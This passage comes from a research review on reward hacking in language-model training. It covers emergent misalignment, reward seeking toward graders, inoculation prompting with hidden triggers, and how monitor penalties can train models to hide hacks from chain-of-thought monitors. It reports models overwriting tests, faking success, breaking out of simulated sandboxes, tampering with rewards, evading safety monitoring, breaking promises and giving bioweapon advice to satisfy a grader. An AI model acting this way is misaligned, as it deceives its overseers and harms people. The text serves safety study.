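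The two groups' numbers aren't directly comparable either. The judges Anthropic used counted gibberish, evasive answers and even some sensible safety advice from the open models as misaligned, so Golechha and colleagues replaced them with a single judge that was stricter about what counts as misaligned. With this judge, even finetuning Olmo 32B on insecure code, the original method for producing emergent misalignment, raised the combined score by only about 4 points, so the effects of the hacking runs look less weak by comparison.

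### Widespread hacking without broad misalignment

Another 2026 experiment produced more varied hacking and almost no broad misalignment. The researchers trained GPT-OSS 120b and Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of hackable coding environments. They used no synthetic documents, so the models had to find the hacks themselves. Many hacks depended on the task, which made it harder to succeed by memorising one trick.

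The models overwrote tests, read the expected answers, and did calculations before the timer started. GPT-OSS also replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reported success. It often wrote that it was going to cheat before doing so.

Both models also hacked more on tasks unlike those in training, including ImpossibleBench and the chess experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues, but the hacking generalised unevenly. In a maze environment, the models rarely looked for the file that computed their reward, though they exploited it successfully when they found it. On unfamiliar tasks, they often tried only the first exploit they came up with, which suggested to the researchers that training had taught them a set of tricks and only a slight drive to use them.

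Both models scored close to zero on the misalignment tests from Anthropic's earlier work, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, which it had also done before training. Automated audits and long conversations with the models also showed little change.

The researchers then tried to make the hacking more corrupting by adding a prompt, partway through training, that said hacking was evil and the model must never do it. If permission makes a hack more innocent, a model should learn something worse from hacking against such a prompt. The hack rate dropped briefly and recovered, but after about 50 steps the misalignment scores had barely changed. This is a rather weak test of defiance, because the models never mentioned the prompt in their reasoning. They had learned to hack before it was added and may have learned to ignore it.

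Golechha et al. got a puzzling result when they trained Olmo 7B under six different instructions about hacking. The models trained with prompts that permitted hacking disrupted monitors and framed colleagues most often, although the differences weren't clear. They had trained these models with a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, and later found more misalignment without it.

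The Kimi and GPT-OSS result may be less unusual than it looks. One researcher commented on it that several earlier attempts to cause emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the effect is less dependable than the published record suggests. Both models did become broadly misaligned after supervised finetuning on bad examples, so they weren't immune. The researchers also had more trouble training Kimi, and nearly all of their environments involved software, so longer or more varied training might have produced a different result.

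### Harm in pursuit of a score

In an experiment it described in August 2026, Anthropic found much worse behaviour after training an Opus-class model on 80 of its own environments that it knew were hackable. A model had hacked some of them during a real training run, and reviewers had found loopholes in the others.

The trained model strongly pursued high scores and would take potentially harmful actions to get them. Anthropic tested it in simulated scenarios, some drawing on security incidents from that summer, in which another language model made up the results of every action. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated computer systems, including some belonging to other organisations. It would also tamper with its own reward function, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. To satisfy a grader, it gave advice on building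 biological weapons.

In the same security simulations, the model misbehaved more after this training than before it, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that the training caused the change, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the hacks. More training on demanding tasks might make a model more single-minded even with sound graders, so a model trained on repaired versions of the 80 environments would have been a better comparison. All 80 environments were also hackable, which isn't true of Anthropic's production mix. Anthropic says that cheating in training isn't the only cause of misalignment or of the summer's incidents.

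The harmful actions that Anthropic describes were mostly ways to complete a task or satisfy a grader, unlike the malicious answers in the usual picture of emergent misalignment, which serve no such purpose. Developers should distinguish the two because they call for different tests and remedies, even if the difference may not matter to someone whose computer system the model attacks.

### Siding with the grader

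Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that tries to help the user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

They trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users preferred ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

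gap = share using comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share using them when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The documents had to describe two parties with conflicting preferences because, in earlier trials, models given one party's preference acted as if the others shared it.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most tests, the method correctly identified whom the model was trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four evaluations.

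They then applied it to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, whereas a general improvement at absorbing documents would probably have widened all the gaps. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

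Højmark and colleagues also used the method to test honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise and fail or break it and finish. The documents each model saw before the test described graders as rewarding either honesty or finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when graders reward finishing | Broke the promise when graders reward honesty | Gap |
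|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents didn't cause its dishonesty. Most of the change came from telling it that graders wanted honesty. In some attempts, the model reasoned about what leadership wanted and then followed the grader's preference. The pattern was the same in a second scenario, which pressured the model to falsify a report.

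This behavior is hard to explain as malice. A malicious model might behave well when it thought it was being watched, but it would have no obvious reason to switch to whichever quotation marks the grader preferred. A fixed set of tricks is also hard to reconcile with the behavior, because the model adapted to preferences it had only just learned.

Højmark and colleagues then tested GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 models that another group had trained to hack, very likely the ones from the experiment above. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader was larger in the trained models than in the originals, rising from 33 to 86 points for GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. If these are the same models, GPT-OSS learned to follow its grader much more closely while its scores on the misalignment tests stayed near zero.

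This is compatible with the poor exploration that the other researchers saw. A model may readily do what it knows a grader rewards but make little effort to find out what an unfamiliar grader rewards. In the maze, the model first had to look for the file.

The o3 result may not apply to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the measurement on public checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. This was ordinary training that researchers had not filled with hacks, so the result doesn't show what would happen to an Olmo model that learned to hack. But it counts against assuming that all such training produces a reward seeker.

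### What reward selects for

Why might training favour reward seeking over malice? Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. Leaving out some detail, the idea is that

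change in how common a trait is ≈ step size × covariance(reward, trait)

The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait earn more reward than attempts without it, even if the trait doesn't cause the higher reward. In a simulation from *Trait Hitchhiking*, reward depended only on an answer's quality, but an unrelated trait still spread if it tended to appear in good answers and declined if it tended to appear in bad ones. A trait that never appeared in any answer couldn't spread.

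Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the platform task and two pass. In four of the eight, the model reasons about what the tests will check. If both passes are among those four, the covariance between passing and this reasoning is 2/8 − (2/8 × 4/8) = 0.125, and the reasoning becomes more common. If only one pass is among them, the covariance is 1/8 − (2/8 × 4/8) = 0, and the reasoning does not tend to become more common.

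Reasoning about the tests can help a model hack or write a correct program, so training could reinforce it in almost any environment. Malice, by contrast, rarely helps code pass a test, and a coding task offers few chances to express it. If learning to hack makes a model malicious, it must do so indirectly, by changing something in the network that also affects the model's behavior elsewhere.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model could generalise from doing bad things to being a bad model if it regards hacking as bad and itself as the one doing it. The effect would then depend on how the model already views hacking and itself, which may be one reason it appears in only some experiments.

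More varied training environments should select more strongly for reward seeking. If 100 environments each have a different hole, a trick that exploits one hole earns reward only there, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 100. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model. The less likely the AI is to reason about reward at the start, the more diverse its training must be before that reasoning dominates, but enough diversity still makes it dominate. Apollo Research's framework also predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours general strategies such as reward seeking.

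A schemer, a model that behaves well in training only to protect some long-term goal, would also gain from varied training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a schemer needs extra reasoning to decide whether scoring well still serves that goal. Because training never uses the part of this reasoning that would make the model stop pursuing the score, that part might weaken until the model simply pursues the score. No one has measured this, and a capable model might do the extra reasoning easily.

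### Why the experiments disagree

One possible explanation is that documents about reward hacking give a model a ready-made idea of hacking as a single kind of behaviour, perhaps one with a bad reputation, and reinforcement learning then strengthens the whole idea. This would fit the results for Olmo, which was trained on such documents, and for Kimi, which wasn't.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* shows that documents about hacking can change how often a model hacks. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on text that described Claude either as a frequent hacker or as one that never hacks, without demonstrating any hacks. In one of Anthropic's Haiku models, the first description raised the hacking rate from 4.1 to 7.2 percent and the second lowered it to 2.9 percent. Realistic training afterwards removed most of the worst effects, such as overwriting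 tests. In a separate experiment, supervised training reduced reward seeking to very low levels before the models trained in a toy environment that rewarded hacking. All of them then hacked more, but those trained on text about a hacking Claude sought reward much more than the others. Documents in a model's training data may therefore affect what it learns from a hack, even when ordinary tests detect no effect.

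*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that the way a model's original training text discusses AI affects the model's alignment, and that later training weakens this effect without removing it. Recent models have probably read about reward hacking on the internet, so it is difficult to find one without implanted knowledge of it. However, synthetic documents aren't necessary for misalignment. Some of the UK institute's models became misaligned when only the prompt described the hacks, and Jose and Stastny's Llama model also misbehaved after training with hints. The documents probably strengthen the effect, and a detailed prompt may have some of the same influence.

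Researchers have suggested opposite effects of training on more varied hacks. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models memorised the three hacks, and that more varied hacks would have produced more misalignment. In the Kimi and GPT-OSS experiment, the hacks were more varied and there was less misalignment. Its researchers considered whether a model that learns one hack comes to see itself as a cheater, while a model that learns many only gains more techniques, but they admit that they thought of this explanation after the experiment.

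The results make more sense if training on a variety of hacks mainly encourages reward seeking. GPT-OSS became much more responsive to its grader without becoming malicious, and Anthropic's model, trained in 80 environments, did harmful things to score well. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because the two models behaved very differently. A clean test would be to train one model on three kinds of hack and a copy on fifty, with the same number of rewarded hacks in each run.

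Prior safety training might protect a model. Kimi and GPT-OSS had already completed their developers' training, while the UK team started the Olmo models from earlier checkpoints and skipped most of the usual later stages. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits improved behaviour well beyond the areas it covered, and that the improvement held up under adversarial pressure. Anthropic's finding that alignment environments reduce both hacking and reward seeking is consistent with this. The late o3 checkpoint, which was very sensitive to its grader, had no safety training.

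But safety training could also make the damage worse. If a model has firmly learned that it is good, its hacks might teach it that it isn't, while a model with no settled character would have less to overturn. Golechha and colleagues raise this possibility because many open models have a weak sense of self and can't reliably give their own names. It would also help explain why Anthropic saw stronger effects in Claude, which gets a lot of character training. The published comparisons don't show which view is right, because models with different safety training also differ in size, developer and the rest of their training.

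The same problem affects comparisons between model families, although some families clearly learn to hack more easily than others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes tests with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly through reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to hack. The researchers then finetuned several models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35 percent. When they weren't asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent and Qwen fewer than 5 percent.

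The two models were about equally able to find the holes, but they differed in their readiness to use them. EleutherAI didn't test for broader misalignment, but its results look odd alongside the others. GPT-OSS takes up hacking readily and becomes more attentive to its grader, yet shows little broad misalignment after reinforcement learning. Olmo showed the most misalignment in the UK experiments, but vigji found no increase in reward seeking from Olmo's normal training. If this pattern held in identically trained models, it would be good evidence that reward seeking and broad misalignment are separate effects.

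### Tests with nothing to win

The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Many misalignment tests involve asking a model about its goals or giving it a chance to do harm that would bring it no reward. These are reasonable tests for malice, but a reward seeker may score near zero on them because it has nothing to pursue. Anthropic's simulations gave the model a task and put obstacles in its way, and a reward seeker would be expected to misbehave under those conditions. The Kimi and GPT-OSS researchers saw the same division, with undesired behaviour mostly confined to tests where the model could see or guess what would score.

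Tests can also make a reward-seeking model look better than it is. When Golechha and colleagues told a misaligned Olmo 32B model that it was in an evaluation, its misbehaviour fell more than when they told it to act ethically. The samples were small, but the result is consistent with a model that responds more to being evaluated than to ethical instructions. Højmark and colleagues likewise saw OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treat a conflict between grader and user as a test, and side with the user because it thought that was what the test called for.

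Reward seeking is currently the better-supported result of training that rewards hacks. It appeared in a production run of o3, in two open models trained to hack, and in Anthropic's model, and the selection argument plausibly explains it. OpenAI researchers read the reasoning of a model that often referred to its graders, and found no malicious persona behind its misaligned actions. That model rarely succeeded in hacking its environments, so it is better evidence about reward seeking than about the effects of hacking.

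There is some evidence for a malicious character, but it is less consistent. Olmo 7B framed a colleague in 71 percent of attempts, which reward seeking doesn't obviously explain. But it disrupted a monitor in only 3 percent, and a generally malicious model should have done so more often. The model may have learned something specific to the framing scenario, or a character that appears only in certain situations.

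Reward seeking can still be dangerous. Meinke blames it for an incident in which OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded that particular action, so the models must have worked out that it would help them score. This is an interpretation of the incident rather than an experimental result, but Anthropic's simulations make it believable.

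Reward seeking may arise even without hacks. An accurate grader gives a reward seeker and an honest model the same reward for the same correct program, so fixing the grader removes the chance to cheat but not necessarily the motive. In the GPT-OSS experiment, the original model already leaned toward the grader by 33 points. Training on hacks greatly increased its attention to the grader, which is a good reason to remove as many hacks as possible.

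## Does inoculation hold outside the tests it passes?

A model that passes the standard misalignment tests after inoculation prompting may never have learned to misbehave, or it may have learned to misbehave only when something in the prompt resembles its training (conditional misalignment). Standard tests can't distinguish these possibilities unless they happen to include a cue that triggers the misbehavior.

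A rare cue might do little harm, but a cue as broad as a request for code would come up constantly, because developers train models on programming tasks and then sell them as programming assistants. Africa and Holmes found that restoring the inoculation prompt brought back hard-coding, the hack they had trained on. Broad misalignment can also return, sometimes in response to prompts few developers would think to test.

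### Misalignment that survives harmless training

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad training examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and adding an inoculation prompt. All the experiments used small-scale supervised finetuning. They measured misalignment mostly with eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each.

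One dataset consisted of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After training on a mix with 20 percent fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 4.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 percent were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

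They also mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. Here the cue was a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, that told the model to put its answer in a Python string. The prompt didn't ask for anything harmful.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
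| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, only insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |

Cutting the share of insecure code from 90 to 20 percent lowered GPT-4o's rate with the cue by only about a tenth. This is a concern for developers who rely on hardening, because repairing most of the environments leaves a similar mixture. If reinforcement learning works the same way, the remaining hacks could teach a habit that appears only in settings like the flawed environments.

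Harmless training afterwards worked much better than the mixtures. The model gave misaligned answers only 0.41 percent of the time when the cue was present. Dubiński and colleagues point out that this is still about ten times the rate without the cue, and that the original model never gave such answers. The result may also not carry over to larger systems. The paper reports that when Anthropic gave chat-based safety training to models that had learned to hack, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests of the models working as agents. This looks like the same effect, with agentic work acting as the cue.

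### When permission becomes the cue

Inoculation gives the model an innocent reason for the bad behaviour. An earlier dataset did something similar by having users ask for insecure code for teaching, and researchers had found no broad misalignment in models trained on it. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and presented the test questions as material for a class, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. In GPT-4o the effect was negligible, at 0.3 percent. The teaching requests were worded in many different ways, so a model can evidently learn a cue of this kind even when its training data doesn't repeat a fixed sentence.

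They then trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt Tan and colleagues used, which calls the model a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers under some innocent system prompts, including one telling it to be "maximally truth-seeking". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did so under these prompts. This comparison matters because a prompt that asks for malice can make an ordinary model misbehave too.

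In the most extreme case, researchers hid 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography among 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 asked for answers in an unusual format. Without inoculation, models trained on this data gave their name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers when the test question used that format. Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed the persona in nine of ten runs. When the researchers put the prompt back, those nine models called themselves Hitler almost every time, more often than the models trained without inoculation.

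Other prompts also brought out the persona. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and brought it out up to 90 percent of the time in others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters did so. But a different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar wordings brought it back. So the choice of inoculation prompt can determine how many triggers the model has, but two examples aren't enough to predict how many a given prompt will leave.

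### Why an opposite instruction can act as a cue

A person told never to adopt an unexpected character would know what to avoid, but the model's training gave it no reason to treat that instruction differently from the inoculation prompt. Every bad example followed the same sentence, and no example showed how to respond to a similar sentence with a different meaning. The model could therefore tie the behaviour to any feature of that sentence, including its topic, which the prohibition shares.

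Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for this inside the model. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the text so far at one layer of the network. They recorded it just before the model began its answer and scored each test prompt by

similarity = average over questions of cos(hidden state with the test prompt, mean hidden state in inoculated training)

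The researchers finetuned two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice, using the same "malicious, evil" inoculation prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 percent with the inoculation prompt. Across all the test prompts, misalignment tended to rise with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The rank correlation was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. It was only 0.67 and 0.51 when the researchers used a separate language model to compare the prompts' texts.

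They repeated this with models trained to answer in capital letters. Similarity between hidden states predicted which prompts would bring the capitals back, with correlations of at least 0.90, while similarity between the texts did not. This suggests a practical way to search for triggers, since a developer could rank thousands of ordinary prompts by hidden-state similarity and test the closest ones first. The experiments don't prove that the similar state causes the behaviour. The search would work best for a known inoculation prompt, because with hacks that nobody has noticed, the developer wouldn't know which training examples to compare against.

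If the trouble is that training never draws the distinction, a developer can add examples that do. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside 5 percent of the data as clean examples, which showed the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. They paired these examples with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted behaviour, including some that forbade it, and kept the inoculation prompt for everything else. Across six setups, the unwanted behaviour appeared much less often under ordinary prompts, including kinds of prompt not used in training.

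The method depends on the clean examples containing no bad ones. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues mixed bad examples in with them, the unwanted behaviour spread again, whereas leaving some clean examples under the inoculation prompt did little harm. A developer should therefore treat as clean only the examples it is sure about, which it could find by thoroughly reviewing a few environments.

The inoculation prompt itself could still trigger misaligned behaviour. In Africa and Holmes's experiments with reckless advice and odd tastes in art, models trained with the inoculation prompt gave misaligned answers 12 to 32 percent of the time when a user typed it, excluding cases where the test was uninformative. With their own token method, the figure was at most 8 percent. Someone with access to the model's weights could still find text that restored much of the behaviour in two of the three models.

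Other methods avoid prompts. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested the adapters mentioned earlier and found fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than with prompts, but the variants that preserved more of the wanted behaviour had more triggers. Africa and Holmes also tested a method that sends the updates from flagged examples into extra parameters and deletes those parameters before release. This removes the trait instead of hiding it, but in two of three models it lost more of the wanted behaviour. Unlike inoculation, it also needs someone to flag the bad examples.

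### Closer to reinforcement learning

Most of these models learned from answers they did not write. By Mallen's argument, inoculation should work better in on-policy training, where models learn from their own answers. But the argument depends on hacks staying tied to the inoculation prompt, and that tie also lets the prompt trigger them. So it gives a reason to expect good behaviour when the prompt is absent, but not when someone restores it.

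Dubiński and colleagues approximated on-policy training with trivia questions. Their inoculation prompt instructed models to answer trivia with obvious falsehoods and everything else truthfully. They then trained GPT-4.1 either on its own false answers or on answers from Qwen3-32B. They discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a" so that the model would have something to learn from its own answers.

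With the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the general questions 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own falsehoods and 21.6 percent after training on Qwen's. After training on its own answers, prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer had any effect. This is progress, since a trigger that needs the exact wording is much less likely to come up by accident. But the benefit wasn't reliable. In a repeat with two other models, DeepSeek-V3.1 improved substantially and Qwen3-32B did not.

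Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the inoculation prompt was 18.4 percent after training on Qwen's ordinary answers and 3.1 percent after training on answers that came with Qwen's reasoning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning works as a longer inoculation, since it typically explains that the user wants a wrong answer. But when they deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers that followed it, the rate was 6.3 percent, so about four-fifths of the improvement remained without the reasoning. Those answers may have differed from the ordinary ones, or the empty markers left where the reasoning had been may have changed what the model learned.

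Khalifa and colleagues used reinforcement learning, and the hacking almost disappeared without the inoculation prompt. They conclude that the hacking depends on the prompt and has not become a deep part of the model. That seems right, but the result doesn't show whether the prompt inoculated the model or became a password for hacking, because either one, working perfectly, would produce it. Telling them apart would require tests with prompts that partly resemble the original.

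### How much of the protection comes from changing the prompt?

An inoculation experiment adds a sentence with a particular meaning to the training prompts, which also makes them different from the test prompts. Riché and Warncke attribute some of inoculation's apparent protection to this difference rather than to the sentence's meaning, because models often tie what they learn to any fixed feature of their training prompts. They call this tendency conditionalization.

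Suppose that finetuning makes 20 percent of a model's answers misaligned when training and testing use the same neutral prompt. Using an inoculation prompt in training lowers the rate to 4 percent, while using an unrelated sentence about honey instead lowers it to 12 percent. Then eight points of the inoculation prompt's 16-point reduction come from changing the prompt between training and testing, and only the other eight come from its meaning.

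Riché and Warncke ran controls of this kind with irrelevant facts and personas, such as a perfume designer in New York. In one setup, the training data consisted of harmless reward hacks, such as padding a glossary with near-duplicates because the user had promised to judge it by the number of terms. Misalignment fell substantially without any inoculation when they trained with Qwen's default system prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant." Inoculation prompts also lowered it, but most of that effect disappeared when they varied the prompt's wording from example to example. They also warn that some prompts may appear to work only because they leave the model nothing to learn.

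The evidence for Riché and Warncke's argument is uneven. Irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more in the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, and the attempt to repeat Wichers and colleagues' coding experiment was inconclusive. Each data point came from a single training run on a fairly weak model. Riché and Warncke think some earlier findings overstated the effect, but not that the findings were wrong. They also believe that when inoculation works well, it works mainly through the prompt's meaning.

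Another experiment supports that view. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut misalignment in three small models from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent, and that inoculation prompts worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt, which would not happen if the prompt were simply a password. But a reply in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* describes an experiment by Alex Cloud in which a random string protected about as well as a real inoculation prompt. With the prompt present, Cloud's model was more misaligned than it would have been without inoculation. Both mechanisms evidently exist, and either could appear in a new setup.

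### Permission taught through documents

Jose and Stastny provide some of the best evidence that inoculation works in reinforcement learning. In the Llama experiment described earlier, they did five runs of each condition that used prompts. Their misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight come from conversations in which an automated auditor puts the model in awkward situations, and the other two come from giving the model a chance to blackmail someone and a chance to frame a colleague.

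The score rose only in runs where the model learned to hack, replicating the link Anthropic had reported. Models trained with an inoculation prompt still learned to hack, but they scored about the same as models that had not learned to hack. The tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so they show that the protection works in ordinary use, but not whether anything can undo it.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the same permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 generated documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and patch weaknesses. The model appeared to accept this. It described hacking favorably, kept its position in a debate with another model, and rated its own hacks more leniently. But after the same reinforcement learning with no inoculation prompt, it was more misaligned (0.37 to 0.55 across four runs) than models that learned to hack without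 training on the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

Part of this gap existed before the model had learned to hack. The documents alone raised its score on the blackmail test from about 0 to about 0.9, for reasons that the researchers don't fully understand. Leaving that test out gives a clearer comparison:

| Model | Score before learning to hack | Score afterwards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
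| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The documents still made things worse, but the increase for ordinary Llama is now quite small. The replication of misalignment from hacking therefore depends heavily on one blackmail scenario, which critics have called unrealistic.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the model already associated hacking with bad behaviour, and that documents can add an association more easily than they can break one. To test this, they wrote other documents claiming that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, models trained on those documents judged actions by their consequences more often, while ordinary Llama's answers did not meaningfully change.

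Another possible explanation comes from Riché and Warncke's argument. A developer removes an inoculation prompt after training, but a belief learned from documents remains. If part of the protection comes from removing the prompt, documents can't provide that part, however firmly the model believes them. Jose and Stastny could have tested this by running the same reinforcement learning with an irrelevant prompt. Whatever the explanation, the model passed a broad set of tests of its beliefs, but the results didn't predict what it would learn next.

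Inoculation prompts don't always work. Jose and Stastny note that the UK AI Security Institute's reproduction found no measurable benefit from them. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (2026), Jose describes trying to inoculate models against a dataset of realistic reward hacks. None of the first prompts cleanly reduced misalignment, and the one that eventually worked borrowed heavily from the prompt used to generate the data.

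### What partial protection is worth

Most of the worrying results about inoculation come from small, supervised experiments. In Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, inoculation cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 percent, according to Riché and colleagues. Dubiński and colleagues accept that the method may work better in production training. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning, and both of these reduced the effect of triggers in the smaller experiments. Reward hacking may also be less closely linked to evil than a Nazi persona is, so inoculation would have a weaker link to break. But Dubiński and colleagues add that misalignment did appear, especially in agentic tests, when Anthropic tried a supervised version that rewrote the prompts after the attempts.

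These are good reasons to expect fewer triggers in production. But Anthropic's figure comes from tests that left out the inoculation prompt, so it doesn't measure how many triggers remain in production.

The defenders' other argument is that less misalignment is better than more, even if some of it is hidden. Dubiński and colleagues agree, provided that developers don't take a clean test as proof of safety. The size of the benefit depends on how often the cue comes up:

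average misalignment = c × (rate with the cue) + (1 − c) × (rate without it)

where c is the share of prompts that contain the cue. Suppose a model without inoculation misbehaves in 10 percent of cases. An inoculated version misbehaves in 30 percent of cases with a cue and 0.1 percent without one. If 1 percent of prompts contain the cue, its average is 0.4 percent, a huge improvement. If half of them do, its average is 15 percent, and inoculation has made things worse. The break-even point is at about a third of prompts.

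An odd sentence about roleplaying would fall far below that point, but a cue such as working as a coding agent could easily exceed it for a model that people use mainly for programming. Averages also understate the risk from anyone who deliberately looks for the cue, although they could often make an uninoculated model misbehave too. Present evidence supports using inoculation as a backup for hacks that get past review, but not leaving known flaws in place because the model has been inoculated.

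### A test that could settle it

A developer with production environments could answer most of these questions. It would start several training runs from the same checkpoint, on the same mix of tasks, including some environments known to be hackable. One set of runs would have no added prompt, another would have an inoculation prompt, and a third would have an irrelevant sentence in the same place. A fourth set would use repaired versions of the hackable environments. All the models would write out their reasoning and learn from their own attempts. Because an inoculation prompt makes hacking more common, the developer would also need to compare the models after similar numbers of rewarded hacks.

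Testers would then have to search for cues that bring out bad behaviour. The tests should include long agentic tasks with the same tools and file layouts as in training, ordinary customer prompts, the inoculation prompt, and close and opposite variants of it. Testers could use Kwon and colleagues' similarity measure to find more candidate cues. They should give every model the same prompts, including the one from the repaired environments, because an instruction to hack may bring out bad behaviour in any model.

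| Result when the prompt resembles training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The inoculated model behaves like the one from repaired environments | The misaligned lesson is absent or very weak |
| The inoculated model behaves like the one with no added prompt | Inoculation has only hidden the lesson behind a cue |
| The irrelevant sentence protects as well as the inoculation prompt | Changing the prompt did the work, and permission did not |

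The result would probably fall somewhere between these, and detecting small rates would take a lot of testing. For example, if none of 800 answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be almost 0.4 percent. Anthropic has already compared production training with and without inoculation, so it would mainly be adding the irrelevant prompt and a much wider search for triggers.

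## Do hacks stay visible under training pressure?

Developers can only repair flaws they know about, and most ways of finding them depend on the model leaving readable signs of its hack. A monitor checks the model's code, actions and chain of thought for these signs, while disclosure means asking the model to write them down. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can use such evidence to tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

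Some signs of a hack are hard to remove. For example, a program that exits before the tests must contain the line that makes it exit. But the subtler hacks that peralice found can look like ordinary engineering in the code, so the model's intent may show only in its reasoning. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

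Training affects the signs of a hack as it affects anything else the model writes. If attempts that show these signs get less reward than attempts that don't, the signs become rarer, even if the model hacks as often as before.

### Rewarding the hacks a monitor misses

Suppose that four of eight attempts at the platform task are hacks and the other four fail honestly. In two of the hacks, the model's reasoning announces the early exit, and a monitor that relies on the reasoning flags them. In the other two, the reasoning doesn't mention it, and the monitor misses them. The developer could treat the flagged attempts in several ways:

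| Treatment of flagged attempts | Advantage of a described hack | Advantage of an undescribed hack | Advantage of an honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward of 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Give a reward of 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Give a reward of −1 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0 |
| Drop them from the update | no update | +1.41 | −0.71 |

The last three treatments stop training from reinforcing the described hacks, but they all increase the undescribed ones more than training without a monitor would. A monitor that caught all four hacks would remove this problem. With an imperfect monitor, the result depends partly on whether it is easier for the model to stop hacking or to stop describing its hacks.

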